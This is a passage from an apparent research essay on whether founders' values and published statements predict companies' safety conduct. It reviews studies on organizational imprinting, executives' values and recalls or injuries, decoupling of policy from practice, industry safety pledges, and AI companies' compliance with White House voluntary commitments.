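|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Love of the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Current skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
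| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Current skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Current skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |

The star blueprint was the least stable: fewer than half of the companies that started with it kept it. About half kept the engineering blueprint, and half of those that dropped it became bureaucracies. Apart from engineering, the groups are so small that one or two companies could change the ranking. The other 70 founders described mixtures that fit none of the five blueprints.

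In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) studied the first 100 companies and found that the founder's blueprint influenced which personnel policies a company adopted and when, and how soon it appointed a full-time human resources manager.

Using annual figures from about 100 companies between 1991 and 1995, Baron and colleagues found that more employees left companies that had changed their blueprint. The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which suggests that people left because the company was no longer the one they had joined. Companies with higher staff turnover then had slower revenue growth.

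Hannan and colleagues followed 154 companies until mid-2001, by which time 28 had failed. Companies that had changed their blueprint failed at about three times the rate of those that had not, after adjustment for industry, revenue and economic conditions. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to survival. None of the 11 companies founded on the commitment blueprint failed, but in a group that small this would happen about one time in ten even if the blueprint made no difference.

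It is less clear that changing the blueprint caused the failures. The researchers recorded the change before the companies failed, so the failure cannot have prompted it. But Rigoglioso (2007), summarizing the project for Stanford's business school, reports that companies sometimes tightened control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. A company running out of money might change its blueprint and then fail even if the change did no harm. Adjusting for revenue only partly solves this problem. The turnover result has a similar weakness. Nobody knows exactly when each blueprint changed, so some companies may have changed theirs because people were already leaving.

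Despite these risks, about half of the companies had changed their blueprint on at least one dimension. In the earlier sample, 64% of companies still run by a founder had kept it entirely, compared with 24% of companies run by someone else. This gap probably exaggerates how much a founder's staying matters. The researchers measured change by comparing a founder's answers with the chief executive's, and the same person may have given both if a founder still ran the company. A new chief executive could also describe the company quite differently from the founder even if its employees had noticed little change.

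The founders described their original ideas several years later, and people often revise such memories. Baron and colleagues reasonably reply that if founders had adjusted their stories to fit the present, the current chief executive's blueprint should have predicted how bureaucratic the company had become at least as well as the one the founder remembered. They found that only the founder's blueprint predicted it.

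The project's researchers did not ask about safety, but their findings suggest one way a founder's worry about danger could keep influencing a company after the founder's attention has moved elsewhere. If a company recruits people by promising to be careful, as Amodei says Anthropic has often done, breaking the promise could drive away its most experienced staff. That risk would make the company more reluctant to break the promise, though investors might still insist that it do so.

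### How long a company's culture lasts

In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied culture in a much larger group of companies, using 55,377 annual observations of 6,917 companies listed on US stock markets between 2002 and 2021. They measured culture from earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from investors and analysts. A program counted language associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, and the researchers added the five scores.

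They sorted companies into four groups by score each year and followed the groups for a decade. At the start, the top quarter scored 14.2 points higher than the bottom quarter on average. Ten years later the gap was 8.1 points, more than half its original size.

They then estimated how much of the variation in culture was associated with the company and how much with its chief executive. In a subsample of 2,587 companies, their model accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Stable differences between companies made up 86% of that explained part, and differences between chief executives made up 13%. Most chief executives in the data ran only one company, which makes the two hard to separate. Among 122 companies linked by executives who had moved from one to another, the figures were 95% and 1%.

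The 86% includes the effect of anything about a company that stays the same, such as its industry, so it does not measure founders' influence. A drug company will talk about innovation every year whoever founded it. In a better test, Li and colleagues found that a company's early culture predicts its later culture when industry, size and profitability are held constant. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher when it listed on the stock market scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years. But the typical company had existed for nine years when it listed, so this "initial" culture was measured well after the founding.

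When the researchers excluded the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, early culture still predicted later culture. However, they estimated that the link had weakened by about a third ten years after the company went public.

They also tried to trace early culture back to founders. They inferred each founder's ancestry from their surname and looked up the founder's birthplace and the state of the economy when the founder turned 24. Companies had higher culture scores if their founders' ancestors came from countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty, and lower scores if their founders began work in a recession. The researchers think these effects are probably causal because companies do not select their founders, although founders do choose what kind of company to start. Together, the founder's background and the company's own characteristics explained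 only about 14% of the variation in early culture. A surname is a very indirect guide to what somebody believes, and the study did not examine what founders had said.

The main score could stay steady while a company changed if its executives prepared for every earnings call in the same way. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with about four million employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, and differences between companies accounted for 93% of the explained variation. Employees writing anonymously have little reason to repeat what executives tell investors, so the persistence probably doesn't come only from executives' habits of speech. But the reviews describe a company and don't record its decisions, which can change while its reputation among staff stays the same.

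Spending decisions seem to depend more on who is in charge. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to capital spending, differences between companies made up 54% of the explained variation and differences between chief executives 45%. A budget for preventing accidents may be more like capital spending than like the language of an earnings call. If so, a new chief executive could cut it long before anyone noticed a change in the culture.

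Culture lasts partly because companies choose people who suit it, and people who don't suit it leave. New chief executives whose ancestry suggested a very different attitude to uncertainty from their predecessor's were more likely to be gone within three years. Culture can change slowly even when the new leader wants to change it. A year after replacing Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, Dara Khosrowshahi acknowledged that the company's aggressive culture was changing more slowly than he had hoped. But Satya Nadella is widely credited with making Microsoft more innovative. Li and colleagues suggest that major changes in technology or regulation make old cultures less useful and so easier to replace. A founder's imprint may therefore be least reliable in the industries that change fastest.

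### When the founder leaves

A founder's idea can survive the founder's departure but come to serve a different purpose. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The members who stayed passed on the founders' imprint, while new leaders reshaped it. The imprint remained, but its function and the way people expressed it changed. The researchers call this a "sedimented" imprint because later layers settle on the original one.

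Suppose a founder's principle that "safety comes first" originally meant that any engineer could stop a launch. Ten years later, employees might still sincerely repeat the principle, while managers use it to justify launching sooner by arguing that the company's product is safer than its rivals'. A researcher who surveyed the employees would conclude that the founder's idea had lasted, but would probably be wrong if they used it to predict the company's next launch decision.

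In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Kim and Kim found evidence that founders more often help their companies change than protect the original idea. Founders usually leave for reasons connected with how the business is doing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their departure. They therefore studied American start-ups that had lost a founder to premature death. These companies became less likely to change than companies whose founders survived, especially if the death came during a recession. The effect was weaker when the founder had more experience in the same industry, perhaps because experienced founders are more attached to established ways of working.

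A company may stop changing after its founder's death because it has lost the one person who could persuade everyone else to try something new, rather than because it is faithful to the founder. This could also explain why the result seems to conflict with the Stanford project, where blueprints changed more often under new chief executives. A new leader may describe the company differently without being able to reorganize it. The founder often has the most authority to abandon a founding principle, so a founder's early statement may be a poor basis for forecasts while the founder can still change course.

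Founders use that authority in different ways. Becker cites research by Zuzul and Tripsas, which found that founders who saw themselves as discoverers experimented and changed direction when conditions shifted. Those who saw themselves as revolutionaries refused changes they felt would make their product less novel, even when those changes might have helped the company.

### What persists may not be what the founder published

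These studies mostly cover employment and culture, and rarely safety. The closest finding to safety from Li and colleagues is that when a new chief executive came from a company with a higher culture score, the new employer's ratings for product safety and quality tended to improve slightly more. This suggests that people can carry standards from one company to another, but it is based on hired executives and an outside agency's ratings. It doesn't show whether leaders' own values go along with fewer injuries or product recalls.

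Simsek, Fox and Heavey reviewed research on imprinting in *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015) and concluded that the field's fragmentation had blurred understanding of where imprints come from and how they form. Becker's four mechanisms are a plausible explanation, but they are based on one company, Zeiss. In principle they could also apply to safety. A founder could hire safety engineers early, train managers personally, scrap a dangerous product in front of the staff and write a rule that later managers cannot easily remove. But publishing an essay about danger without doing any of these things would leave no imprint.

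Imprints can include habits the founder never meant to pass on. Abbe involved himself in every part of the business, and nobody could persuade him to add a layer of management to handle smaller matters. His successors came to expect the same breadth from the managers below them. Someone reading the Zeiss statutes in 1896 could have predicted that the company would keep a scientist on its management board, but would have had no obvious reason to expect that its department heads would still be responsible for both research and sales half a century and two world wars later.

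## Leaders' values and measured safety outcomes

Leaders can affect safety without leaving a lasting imprint, because they make decisions about it while they are in charge. Management researchers have compared executives' values with product recalls and workplace injuries, which are much closer to safety decisions than the hiring practices and culture scores used in imprinting research. Most of these researchers start from *upper echelons theory*, the idea that a company's choices partly reflect the values and experience of its top executives.

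### How values affect what executives notice

Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict an organization's strategy and performance. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so they rely on shortcuts based on their values and past experience. Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory* describes three filters: executives look in only some directions, notice only some of what is there, and interpret what they notice.

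Suppose the head of a company that makes insulin pumps could look at sales figures, a rival's announcement or a file of customer complaints. One executive might never open the complaints file. Another might open it but skim past four reports of failing batteries. A third might notice the reports and blame careless users, while a fourth might suspect a design fault and stop shipments. The first executive could sincerely deny putting profit before safety.

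Researchers can seldom get executives to take psychological tests, so they usually infer values from information on record, such as an executive's age, education, career or political donations. Hambrick and Mason expected the characteristics of the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than those of the chief executive alone, because chief executives share decisions with their colleagues.

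### Fewer recalls, but slower ones

In *The Politics of Product Safety* (2025), Wowak, Busenbark and colleagues studied 88 firms that issued 4,072 serious recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2015. They used federal records of political donations to gauge how liberal or conservative each firm's top executives were. They expected liberal executives to prioritize customers' safety and conservative ones to emphasize financial returns.

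Firms whose top teams were one standard deviation more liberal than average issued 1.10 fewer serious recalls a year. That is about a third of the average, which was about 3.3 a year if all 88 firms were in the data for all 14 years. But the more liberal teams took 22 days longer to start a recall.

A company may issue few recalls because its products have few faults or because it keeps quiet about them. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that managers may suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent. However, Wowak and colleagues found that firms with more liberal teams had fewer "adverse events" related to product quality, which partly explained why they issued fewer recalls. Better products therefore seem to account for at least some of the difference.

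The delay is harder to explain. Executives who focus on financial returns might recall products quickly to limit lawsuits. Or firms with more liberal teams might prevent the obvious faults, leaving obscure ones that take longer to investigate. The delay would then be a side effect of good prevention, not a sign that executives were reluctant to act.

Which firms are safer depends on the measure. Suppose the average firm issues 3.3 recalls a year and takes 90 days to start each one, which is roughly typical for medical products. Its known faults would stay on the market for a total of 297 days, counting each fault separately. A firm with the more liberal team would issue 2.2 recalls and take 112 days to start each one, for a total of 246 days. That firm has the lower total, but a patient who already has a faulty device would be better off if it came from the firm that takes 90 days. Anyone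 who says that a leader's values predict "safer" conduct has to specify which decision they mean, because the same values can predict better prevention and a slower response.

Politically mixed executive teams had few recalls, like the liberal teams, and started them quickly, like the conservative ones. This finding comes from a follow-up analysis, so it is more tentative than the main results. It is plausible that executives with different values notice different problems. If so, someone who studied only the chief executive's views would miss much of what determines the firm's conduct.

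None of this shows that the executives' values caused the differences. Executives may join companies whose practices already suit them, and their politics can change once they arrive. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studied 823 American firms over 21 years and found evidence that members of top management teams influence one another's politics. An executive's donations may therefore partly reflect the company's influence.

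### Social responsibility in bad years

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, avoided part of this problem by counting only the donations that 249 chief executives made in the ten years before they took the job. They compared these donations with each company's later record on corporate social responsibility (voluntary action for the good of society). Companies with more liberal chief executives improved more on this measure, especially when the chief executive had more power.

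The result about power makes it more likely that the leaders' values had some effect. If boards had just picked chief executives who agreed with the company's existing plans, how powerful those executives were shouldn't have mattered much.

The researchers also found that conservative chief executives cut back on social responsibility when their companies were doing badly, while liberal ones tended to keep it up. In *Left, Right and CSR* (Social Science Space, 2013), they call the conservatives "fair weather supporters". A company's safety spending in a bad year is therefore better evidence of whether its leader values safety for its own sake than its spending in a good year, when even a leader who considers safety optional may pay for it.

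Social responsibility covers much more than safety, and later studies have not always found that it depends on the chief executive's politics. *Red, blue, and purple firms* (2017) used political donations by employees across each company and found that companies with liberal-leaning staff did more on social responsibility. The chief executive's donations may therefore partly reflect the politics of the company's employees.

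### From the chief executive to the front line

*Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) traced how a leader's values reach the workers who might get hurt, which political donations cannot show. It used surveys of 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line employees at 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Where senior managers said the chief executive took safety seriously, supervisors were more likely to say the same of top management as a whole. Employees in those organizations also reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with more supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries.

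*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports simpler correlations with lost-time injuries, which are serious enough to keep someone off work, from up to 65 organizations in the same project. A negative correlation means that higher ratings went with fewer injuries.

| Rating | Who gave it | Correlation with lost-time injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's general ethical leadership | Senior managers | −0.04 |
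| Chief executive's commitment to safety | Senior managers | −0.33 |
| Supervisors' commitment to safety | Employees | −0.47 |
| Top management's commitment to safety | Employees | −0.54 |

Chief executives' general ethics barely predicted injuries, but their commitment to safety predicted them somewhat. The research on attitudes to birth control found a similar difference between general and specific questions. The two highest correlations may be inflated, because the same employees rated their managers and reported the injuries, and someone hurt at work has reason to think that managers don't care about safety.

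A correlation of −0.33 is modest. Someone who knew only whether a chief executive's safety rating was above or below the median could use it to guess whether the organization had more or fewer lost-time injuries than the median. If both measures follow a bell curve, the guess would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Among 31 organizations that took part two years running, the chief executive's rating had a correlation of −0.35 with lost-time injuries a year later, but the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. Tucker found no clear link between chief executives' commitment and less serious injuries.

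The organizations had volunteered, and many had publicly committed to safety. In the 2013–14 survey, 70% of the chief executives who responded led organizations that had signed a provincial safety charter. The researchers also mailed about 1,000 invitations to organizations outside the charter, and only 1% responded. Leaders who care little about safety are therefore probably rare in the data, which could make the link between leaders' values and safety outcomes look weaker than it is among organizations in general.

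The senior managers were also rating what chief executives did, for example whether they considered safety when setting production speeds and gave safety staff enough power. Phil Germain of the Saskatchewan Workers' Compensation Board, which funded the research, said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top* that a leader can hold strong beliefs about safety that never reach the front line because nobody follows up. A founder's published statement is evidence of what the founder believes, but an outsider would need to look inside the company to see whether anyone follows up.

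Organizations can follow up by including safety in senior managers' performance reviews. Those that did had strong support for safety among top managers even when the chief executive was rated low for ethical leadership. In the 2013–14 survey, 91% of 46 chief executives said they had reviewed their organization's safety policy in the past year, but only 64% said they considered safety when evaluating senior managers.

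### Childhood disasters and workplace injuries

In *Shaped by the Storm*, published in *European Financial Management*, Yetaotao Qiu, Michel Magnan and Yu Wang looked for the source of executives' values in their childhoods. They identified where more than 500 chief executives of large American companies had lived between the ages of 5 and 15, and matched those places with county records of natural disasters. Concordia University summarizes the paper in *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*.

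The researchers described the results in Claims Journal in February 2026. They classified the tenth of chief executives whose home counties had suffered the most economic damage as having had an early traumatic experience. Between 2002 and 2011, those executives' companies reported about 24% fewer injuries per hour worked than comparable companies. The difference was larger where the chief executive had more power over the board. Companies led by executives in this group were also more likely to invest in health and safety programs and to reduce excessive workloads, so management decisions seem to explain at least part of the lower injury rates.

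The researchers suggest that living through a disaster makes children more empathetic and responsible, but they did not measure either quality. Also, a tenth of 500 is only about 50 people, so a few unusual companies could have influenced the result.

Other research suggests that disasters affect people differently. *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* compared chief executives who had lived through fatal disasters as children. Those who escaped the worst consequences ran companies that took more financial risks, while those who saw extreme harm ran more cautious ones. A forecaster who knew only that an executive had lived through a flood could not predict whether the executive's company would take more or fewer financial risks. Qiu and colleagues say that general caution does not explain their own result.

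*Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) used federal injury records from the same decade to study "generalist" chief executives, whose careers had given them broad management experience. These executives' companies had injury and illness rates 12.72% lower than other companies'. Zhang and colleagues mention an apparent exception, Elon Musk, a generalist whose rocket company SpaceX has faced scrutiny over its safety record.

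The two teams studied the same ten years because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration changed its reporting rules in 2002 and ended the data program after 2011 when its funding was cut. Researchers who test enough traits against the same records will find some links by chance, so the childhood result would be more convincing if it also held in newer data.

Zhang and colleagues cite other research that links overconfident chief executives to less safe workplaces and greedy ones to safer workplaces. The explanation for the second link is that greedy executives want to avoid the damage an accident would do to their finances and reputation. If this is right, some executives protect workers without caring much about them, and an outsider who predicted their conduct from their values would underestimate how much they do for safety.

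### What is known about founders

Most of the chief executives in this research were hired rather than founders, and the researchers inferred their values from donations, upbringing or colleagues' ratings. Nobody seems to have tested whether founders' published statements predict recalls, injuries or safety violations. Such statements might predict these outcomes better than donations do because they can address safety directly, whereas a donation to a political party also reflects opinions on many other issues, such as taxes and abortion. But founders can tailor their statements to impress investors, which they can't do with childhood experiences such as living through a hurricane.

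Very little research separates founders from other chief executives on any measure of safety. The clearest result concerns pay. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. The study looked at how much of each executive's pay came in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive with options gains if the share price rises but loses nothing if it falls, so options can encourage gambles.

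Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall the following year, but founders were "more or less immune" to this effect. The researchers suggest that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts. But the result could also arise because founders who already own a large part of the company have little to gain from a few more options. The finding concerns only how founders respond to options, not whether their companies have fewer recalls overall.

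Owning a large stake may make a chief executive slower to recall a faulty product. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device companies between 2002 and 2015. A stake two percentage points larger was associated with a delay of 26 more days before a recall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*. The study did not single out founders, and it does not show that a founder with a 20% stake would wait ten times as long. But founders often own much more of their companies than hired executives do. A founder who wants to protect the company might avoid risks that lead to faulty products but also hesitate to announce a fault when one appears.

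## Published company values and what companies then do

Many companies publish values in their own name, and researchers have compared these values with the companies' performance and their employees' opinions. Industry associations and governments have persuaded companies to sign safety pledges, and researchers have checked some of these against pollution records, accident reports and the companies' own disclosures.

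### Why companies adopt rules they don't follow

*Decoupling* is a lasting gap between an organization's formal statements or policies and its daily practice. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that such gaps result from how organizations win support. Investors, courts and regulators expect a respectable company to have certain things, such as a safety department, and may consider it negligent without them. Companies therefore adopt them whether or not they make the work safer. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects an organization from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

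The people doing the work have more immediate problems, and a general rule often suits them badly. Suppose a chemical company requires a supervisor to approve every valve repair before the valve is used again. No supervisor works the night shift, so the mechanics fix the valve, restart the line and get the signature in the morning. Enforcing the rule would stop production every night, while abolishing it would alarm the insurer. Managers can avoid both by not asking when the signatures were added, and an auditor who read only the paperwork would find full compliance.

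Meyer and Rowan did not regard a gap between policy and practice as fraud. People who trust one another to act in good faith may work hard behind the scenes to make things run well, so the gap doesn't prove that a company's leaders are lying. But Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal policies and quite different practices. If they were right, an outsider could learn very little from the policies about which companies are careful.

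The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does, mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the results, as in schools. AI testing is also hard to judge from outside, because most customers can't tell whether a company tested a model enough before releasing it.

### Advertised values and what employees see

In 2011, 85% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a section about their values on their websites. About 80% of companies advertised innovation, and 70% advertised integrity. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) found that these advertised values were unrelated to the companies' performance. The economists suggest that the values are uninformative because they are so easy to claim.

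Employees' opinions were more useful than published values. Guiso and colleagues used two questions about managers' integrity from employee surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. Where employees rated integrity one standard deviation higher, profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher and the share of workers in unions was 0.24 standard deviations lower. These differences are modest. People at a profitable company may also simply think better of their managers. The economists tried to allow for this by adjusting for answers to unrelated questions, and the link remained.

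An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), also compared the websites with the surveys. Whether a company advertised a value was unrelated to whether its employees saw that value in practice. Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' did, which counts against the idea that managers hold the advertised values but fail to pass them on.

The draft included safety, which the economists measured by whether employees agreed that their company was "a physically safe place to work". They suggested that companies like BP might advertise safety to cover up a bad record, which would produce a negative correlation. The correlations they found were negative, but too small to rule out chance. Their category for advertised safety also included work-life balance and flexibility, so a company that promised flexible hours could count as advertising safety.

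Donald Sull and his co-authors made a larger comparison in MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* They collected the official values of more than 500 large organizations and analyzed 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. They weighted all the values on a company's list equally, so each counted for 25% on a list of four and about 5% on a list of 19. They then checked whether companies that emphasized a value more than their industry peers did also received more favorable comments about it.

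The comparison was possible for 444 companies and nine common values, which did not include safety. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative. The correlations for agility, innovation and respect were positive and unlikely to be due to chance, but they were too weak to help a job applicant choose between employers. Employees may judge a company by what it promised them, so people who joined because it promised respect might complain about behavior that others would tolerate.

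The article mentions that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their values before their scandals, and that Boeing listed safety. These examples are only limited evidence against published values, because about 65% of companies that publish values list integrity. Most of those caught in a scandal would therefore have listed it even if doing so made no difference to their conduct.

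### Johnson & Johnson's credo

One of the earliest and most admired of these statements is the credo Robert Wood Johnson wrote for Johnson & Johnson in 1943. Johnson, who ran the company and was the son of a co-founder, wrote that its first responsibility was to the people who used its products and its last was to shareholders.

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-known painkiller. The company recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, which cost roughly $100 million, and its chairman, James Burke, credited the company's credo for the response. Its conduct over talcum powder has a much worse reputation. Tens of thousands of people have sued, alleging that asbestos in the powder gave them cancer and that executives knew for decades that some tests had found asbestos. The company denies that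 its powder contained asbestos or caused cancer. It stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020, and elsewhere in 2023.

The credo's priorities were the same in both cases, but acting on them was much easier in 1982. An outsider had poisoned the capsules, the deaths were on the news, and few people would have bought Tylenol until the company did something. Even an executive who cared only about profit might have ordered the recall. With talc, the evidence built up slowly and experts disagreed about it, while withdrawing the powder could have looked like an admission of guilt. If the plaintiffs are right, the company failed to follow the credo when doing so would have exposed it to blame, but if the company is right, the talc case is little evidence about the credo. Either way, the Tylenol recall doesn't show that the company would follow the credo when safety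 and profit clearly conflict.

### A safety pledge in the chemical industry

A pledge about safety might predict conduct better than a list of values because it is more specific. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care program. Their trade association required its members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

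King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies in the program polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a significant effect. That estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

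Heavy polluters had good reasons to join because they were the most likely targets of lawsuits and protests, and after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members made real progress, but companies that had not made the pledge improved faster, so looking only at members could give the pledge too much credit.

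A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), was less favorable still. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the program's effect from the kind of company that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants.

The same two economists found the opposite pattern for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%, which implies that the rate fell from about 4.3 to 1.3. The estimate relies on regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. It is valid only if that pressure didn't affect accidents in other ways, such as by prompting companies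 to replace old equipment. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Members may have followed the parts of the pledge that also protected the company. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Whatever the reason, membership predicted better safety on accidents but not on pollution.

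King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's program, which other research had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The body that ran the nuclear program gave its own assessments to the federal regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and faced less competition, so the threat of punishment may not have been the only reason for the program's success. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

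### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a business association, that committed them to serving employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, examined how 141 of these companies behaved in 2018 and 2020. They compared the companies with other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups were similar in size, profitability and several other respects.

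The signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for violations of labor law, which included workplace safety, and 10.8 points for environmental violations. The signers did not improve relative to the other companies after signing, though the researchers acknowledge that any improvement might need more time to appear. They left out product safety because violations were too rare to analyze.

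*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion. Signers scored higher on their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and some of those scores rose further after they signed. They were also slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing was a costly signal, because a chief executive who signed and then behaved badly would risk being publicly shamed as a hypocrite.

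Both teams found that ratings agencies scored the signers higher, but they disagree about what the scores measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite evidence that a company's score depends mainly on how much it discloses and is unrelated to its record of violations. If so, the link between signing and scoring well may show only that companies that publish one kind of statement tend to publish others. Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss as evidence because it was a real decision that cost some companies money. But it was a single decision made under intense public pressure, and the difference was slight. Violation records are more relevant to forecasting workplace safety, although they include only the violations inspectors find.

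### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

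In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 specific actions. They split the commitment on model weights into three: storing them securely, running a program to detect insider threats, and restricting access to staff who need it. A company received one point for each action if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had complied, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

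The average score was 53%. The table shows results for the six highest scorers and for Nvidia and Apple. "Testing" covers the commitment to *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model do harm.

| Company | Is the chief executive a co-founder? | Overall score | Testing | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | No | 77% | 67% | 33% |
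| Microsoft | No | 73% | 33% | 67% |
| Amazon | No | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Nvidia | Yes | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Apple | No | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The 16 companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights. That average counts the software company Palantir as zero, but one of the paper's charts shows it with full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

Wang and colleagues used only what companies disclosed, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, so the scores for protecting model weights are probably too low. Other scores are probably too high. Companies that made no audio or image models still received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Meta received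 the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A score based on disclosures can't detect decoupling, because it compares one set of public statements with another. It also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did.

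The ranking partly fits what founders had said. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had warned about AI, scored highest, while Meta and Nvidia, whose founders had played down fears about it, scored lower. But Google and Microsoft, whose chief executives hadn't founded them, scored within about ten points of OpenAI. Nvidia's main business is selling chips, so some of the commitments hardly applied to it. Some companies may also publish more about safety to attract researchers, which would raise their scores even if their practices were no better.

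### Company values and founders' essays

None of these studies tested what founders wrote. Committees choosing values for a website tend to pick words that nobody will object to, so the lists look much alike. Sull and his co-authors found that fewer than a quarter of companies with published values explained how those values helped the company succeed. A founder's essay usually gives reasons, and founders' views vary more than these lists do. Amodei, for example, argues in his essays that a careful company must stay at the frontier. A reader could therefore have expected Anthropic to keep releasing competitive models, which nobody could have inferred from the word "safety" on a list.

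Founders may also have the authority to act on their essays, which a committee that writes a values page usually lacks. These are good reasons to expect founders' essays to predict more than company values do, but they are not evidence that they do. As with the original version of Responsible Care, nobody outside the company checks whether it follows the essay or punishes it for failing to. More specific commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at least give outsiders something to check.

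Employees' opinions of their managers are another source of evidence, and Guiso and colleagues found them informative. Asking employees might reveal more about whether a founder's essay describes how the company works than rereading the essay would.

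## Who can overrule a founder: power, investors and rivals

A founder can sincerely fear a technology, write down exactly what the company should refuse to do, and still be outvoted. How often that happens depends on the founder's *discretion*, which is how free a leader is to act on personal beliefs within the limits set by owners, rivals, law and money. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein developed the idea in 1987 in response to a dispute among management researchers over whether executives' choices or circumstances largely determine what becomes of a company. They argued that each side could be right about different companies, because some leaders have many options and others have almost none.

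A leader's freedom to act depends on the industry, the organization and the leader. A software company can change its product in an afternoon, while an electricity utility may need permission to change its prices. Large, old organizations are harder to redirect than small, new ones. Some leaders also see options that others miss. But leaders can do only what owners, lenders, regulators and other powerful parties will accept.

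### When a founder's beliefs should matter

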